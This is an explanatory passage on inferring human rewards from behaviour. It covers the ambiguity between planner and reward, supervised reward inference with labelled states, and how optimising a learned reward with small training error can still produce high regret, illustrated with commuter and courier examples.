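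A radius for hidden aims, like the radius for the new hospital's mix of patients, has to come from outside knowledge. Besides using a passenger survey, the analyst could check how far the estimates moved in earlier studies when someone later measured an omitted variable.

### A set too wide to be useful

Making the set very wide avoids excluding the truth but can remove any basis for a decision. If the speed weight can be anything from −K to K, the policy with the lowest worst-case regret is to choose a route by coin toss, whatever the value of K. Its worst-case regret is K/2, half that of always choosing one route.

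The factor of one half also appears in a more general result. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) applies a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to an analyst who can't rule out any reward within fixed limits. For every policy, some reward within those limits makes its regret at least half the maximum possible across all policies and rewards. No robust criterion can guarantee lower regret than this without narrowing the set of possible rewards.

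### Behaviour and simplicity are not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann also explain why behaviour alone can't narrow the set. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

Any reward can explain any policy, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always returns that policy. A commuter who takes slow routes may want slow journeys, may want fast ones and choose badly, or may have no preference. Watching the commuter on more road networks can reduce the ordinary ambiguity in IRL but not this ambiguity, because the same kinds of explanation are available on every network.

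A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. By this standard, three absurd explanations are almost as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that ignores it.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
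- The person has the negative of that reward, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The proof starts from the simplest explanation that fits the behaviour. A program can run that explanation to get the policy, then build any of the three with a few more lines. Each of the three is therefore longer than the simplest explanation by at most a small constant.

A more worrying alternative explanation reverses the signs. Someone who wants R and plans fairly well would behave the same way if they wanted −R and had a planner that reversed every reward before acting on it. The programs describing these two explanations differ in length by only a small constant, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer the sensible one. An assistant that accepted the reversed explanation would work against the person.

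These results assume a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could give the shortest code to any explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the explanation people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. They offer three arguments for this. First, a full account must specify the size of every bias, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Second, people disagree about which behaviour is rational. Third, nobody has found a simple rule for separating aims from mistakes.

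The arguments are good evidence that the reasonable explanation is complex, but weaker evidence that a simpler one exists. Human behaviour is complex too, and the reasonable explanation might still be the shortest way to produce it. Even then, it could be only slightly shorter than the reversed explanation. If it is two bits shorter, a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit of program gives it odds of 4 to 1. More observations never change these odds, because both explanations predict the same behaviour.

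Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. They don't think the task is hopeless, since people routinely judge each other's aims and mistakes and often agree, which suggests that people share such assumptions.

### Modest assumptions and labelled rewards

The assumptions need not describe every human bias. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough alone, because someone with a reversed reward and a reversed planner is equally consistent. They therefore also assume either that the person is close to optimal, which excludes the reversed explanation, or that the analyst knows the person's reward in some of the tasks.

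In the version with known rewards, a neural network learns how the person turns rewards into actions. To infer the reward in a new task, the method adjusts a candidate reward until the network reproduces the person's behaviour. The demonstrators were simulated agents moving around a grid, with biases such as short-sightedness, overconfidence and a weakness for nearby rewards.

Learning the planner sometimes gave better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting loss was much larger than the gain from learning the bias. In these experiments, an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person was the better choice. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that people's biases may differ between tasks, which would violate the assumption that they stay the same.

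*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) does not use a planner. The training data consist of many tasks, each with recorded behaviour and a separate set of states labelled with their true reward. One part of a neural network summarises the behaviour, and another uses the summary to predict the reward of any state. Training minimises the squared prediction error. In a new task, the network infers the reward from behaviour alone.

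They prove that with unlimited training data, the inferred reward approaches the average of the true rewards that go with the observed behaviour. Planning with this average gives the highest expected return available from that behaviour. The main conditions are:

- New behaviour and rewards come from the same joint distribution as the training examples.
- The labelled states cover the whole state space.
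- The true reward is continuous.
- The network can represent the correct average, and training finds the best fit.

The guarantee applies to the average over people who behave alike. If half have a speed weight of +1 and half have −1, the method infers zero for each person, and planning with zero is the best it can do on average.

### A test with deliberately poor demonstrations

Schwarzer and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm. Their score is 1 if the arm, or the object it carries, ends at the goal, and 0 if it ends no closer than it started. In one test, the demonstrator indicated where to place an object only by reaching towards the goal, without picking anything up. A policy trained on the inferred reward scored 0.822, compared with 0.903 for a policy trained on the true reward. The standard errors were 0.051 and 0.011, so the difference could be due to chance.

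Standard imitation methods scored zero or less. This comparison isn't very informative, because those methods had no reward labels and were copying a gesture that could never complete the task.

In another test, similar to Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanation, the demonstrator reached for a position offset from the goal, at the extreme its mirror image. The method still inferred rewards that led to near-optimal policies whenever the goal could be worked out from the wrong position. Reward labels can therefore be used to tell a reversed planner from a reversed reward, which was not possible using behaviour and simplicity.

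The labels can be expensive, however. The next table gives the scores for demonstrators who circled around a wrong position.

| Training tasks | Labelled states per task | Reaching a goal | Picking up and placing an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| True reward | – | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The first row uses 12.8 million labels and the fourth uses 8,000. A simulator can supply labels with almost no effort, but a person would have to state how good each situation is. Schwarzer and colleagues describe learning from estimated rather than known rewards as an open problem. If the labels omit comfort, the inferred reward will omit it too.

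The method matched or beat Shah and colleagues' known-reward method on their grid problems for every type of demonstrator. For this comparison, it received the demonstrator's full policy, which an analyst with only a few recorded trips wouldn't have.

Most of its failures occurred because the labelled states didn't cover everywhere a policy might go, so the inferred reward sometimes had false peaks that the policy could exploit. Picking up and placing an object was especially difficult because the reward for that task jumps when the object reaches the goal. This jump also violates the theorem's condition that the reward be continuous.

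### Low training error and high regret

A false peak in the learned reward can cause high regret while adding almost nothing to the training error. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* makes the general point that low training error does not ensure low regret.

Suppose a courier company learns a reward for each road, and one muddy track accounts for 1 in 1,000 training examples. The track's true reward is −5, but its learned reward is +5. The other learned rewards are correct, and the best road is worth 1. The average absolute error over the training examples is 10/1,000 = 0.01, but a planner that maximises the learned reward takes the track every time and earns 6 less per trip than it would on the best road.

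The training error weights each road by how often it appears in the data, whereas the loss depends on how often the new policy uses it. Let δ be the average absolute error. For any policy, let C be the largest ratio between a state–action pair's share of the policy's discounted visits and its share of the training data. The learned reward then misjudges the policy's value by at most Cδ/(1 − γ). Applying this both to the policy that is best under the learned reward and to the truly best policy gives

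regret ≤ (C_learned + C_best)·δ/(1 − γ)

For the courier, C_learned is 1,000, so the bound is at least 10 even though the error is small. Optimisation tends to produce such cases, which is another form of the optimizer's curse.

If the error is at most δ for every state and action, the regret is at most 2δ/(1 − γ), which has the same form as the regret bound for an omitted reward term. Schwarzer and colleagues rely on this stronger kind of accuracy in their theorem, so the labels have to cover the whole state space. In practice, they suggest keeping the policy near labelled states, or repeatedly labelling the states it visits and retraining. Keeping the policy close to the demonstrations, a common safeguard in imitation learning, isn't an option when the demonstrations are deliberately poor.

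A learned reward with only a small error everywhere can still rank policies wrongly. Skalse and Abate showed this with two tiny, opposite rewards, which differ only slightly but rank policies in reverse order. A small error everywhere limits the regret only in absolute terms.

### Checks to run

Testing the estimate in a changed environment is usually the most informative check. The analyst can fit the reward on one network and compare it with a fit on another, instead of holding out random days. For the commuter, the speed-only weight is −0.38 on the old network and 0.45 on a network where comfort is unrelated to speed. A complete reward would have the same speed weight on both. With only 100 days on each network, the expected difference is nearly three standard errors. Agreement between the two fits would be weaker evidence that the reward is complete, because comfort might be related to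 speed in the same way on both networks.

The analyst should also vary the radius until the recommendation changes, then ask someone who knows the task whether the worst case at that radius is plausible. For the commuter, the speed weight reaches zero when the faster route is the more comfortable one on 38% of days, and a transport planner could judge whether that share is plausible.

A similar calculation works with the bound for an omitted term. If the weights are known and one policy scores G more than another on the recorded features, the omitted term can reverse their order only if η is at least G(1 − γ)/2. With G = 5 and γ = 0.99, an omitted reward of 0.025 per step could be enough to reverse the order.

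Inspecting the reward can reveal false peaks, but the raw numbers may mislead because they can include shaping. It is better to remove the shaping first, or to compare the values of different actions in the same state. The analyst should then optimise the reward in a simulator and examine the states that are much more common under the resulting policy than in the training data. Someone who knows the task can judge whether the policy has found a real improvement or an error in the reward.

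New kinds of evidence are most useful when the remaining explanations predict different results. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls a bet from Bob, who is playing confidently. She may want to win money and believe, based on the cards, that she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe, based on his confidence, that he will win. Her call fits both explanations. Evidence about how she estimated her chances, or her choice in a hand where she knew Bob's cards, could distinguish them.

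The analyst could ask the commuter which of two equally comfortable routes they would take, or offer a free trial of both. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people describe their own values, so the analyst should vary the order and check the answers against real choices.
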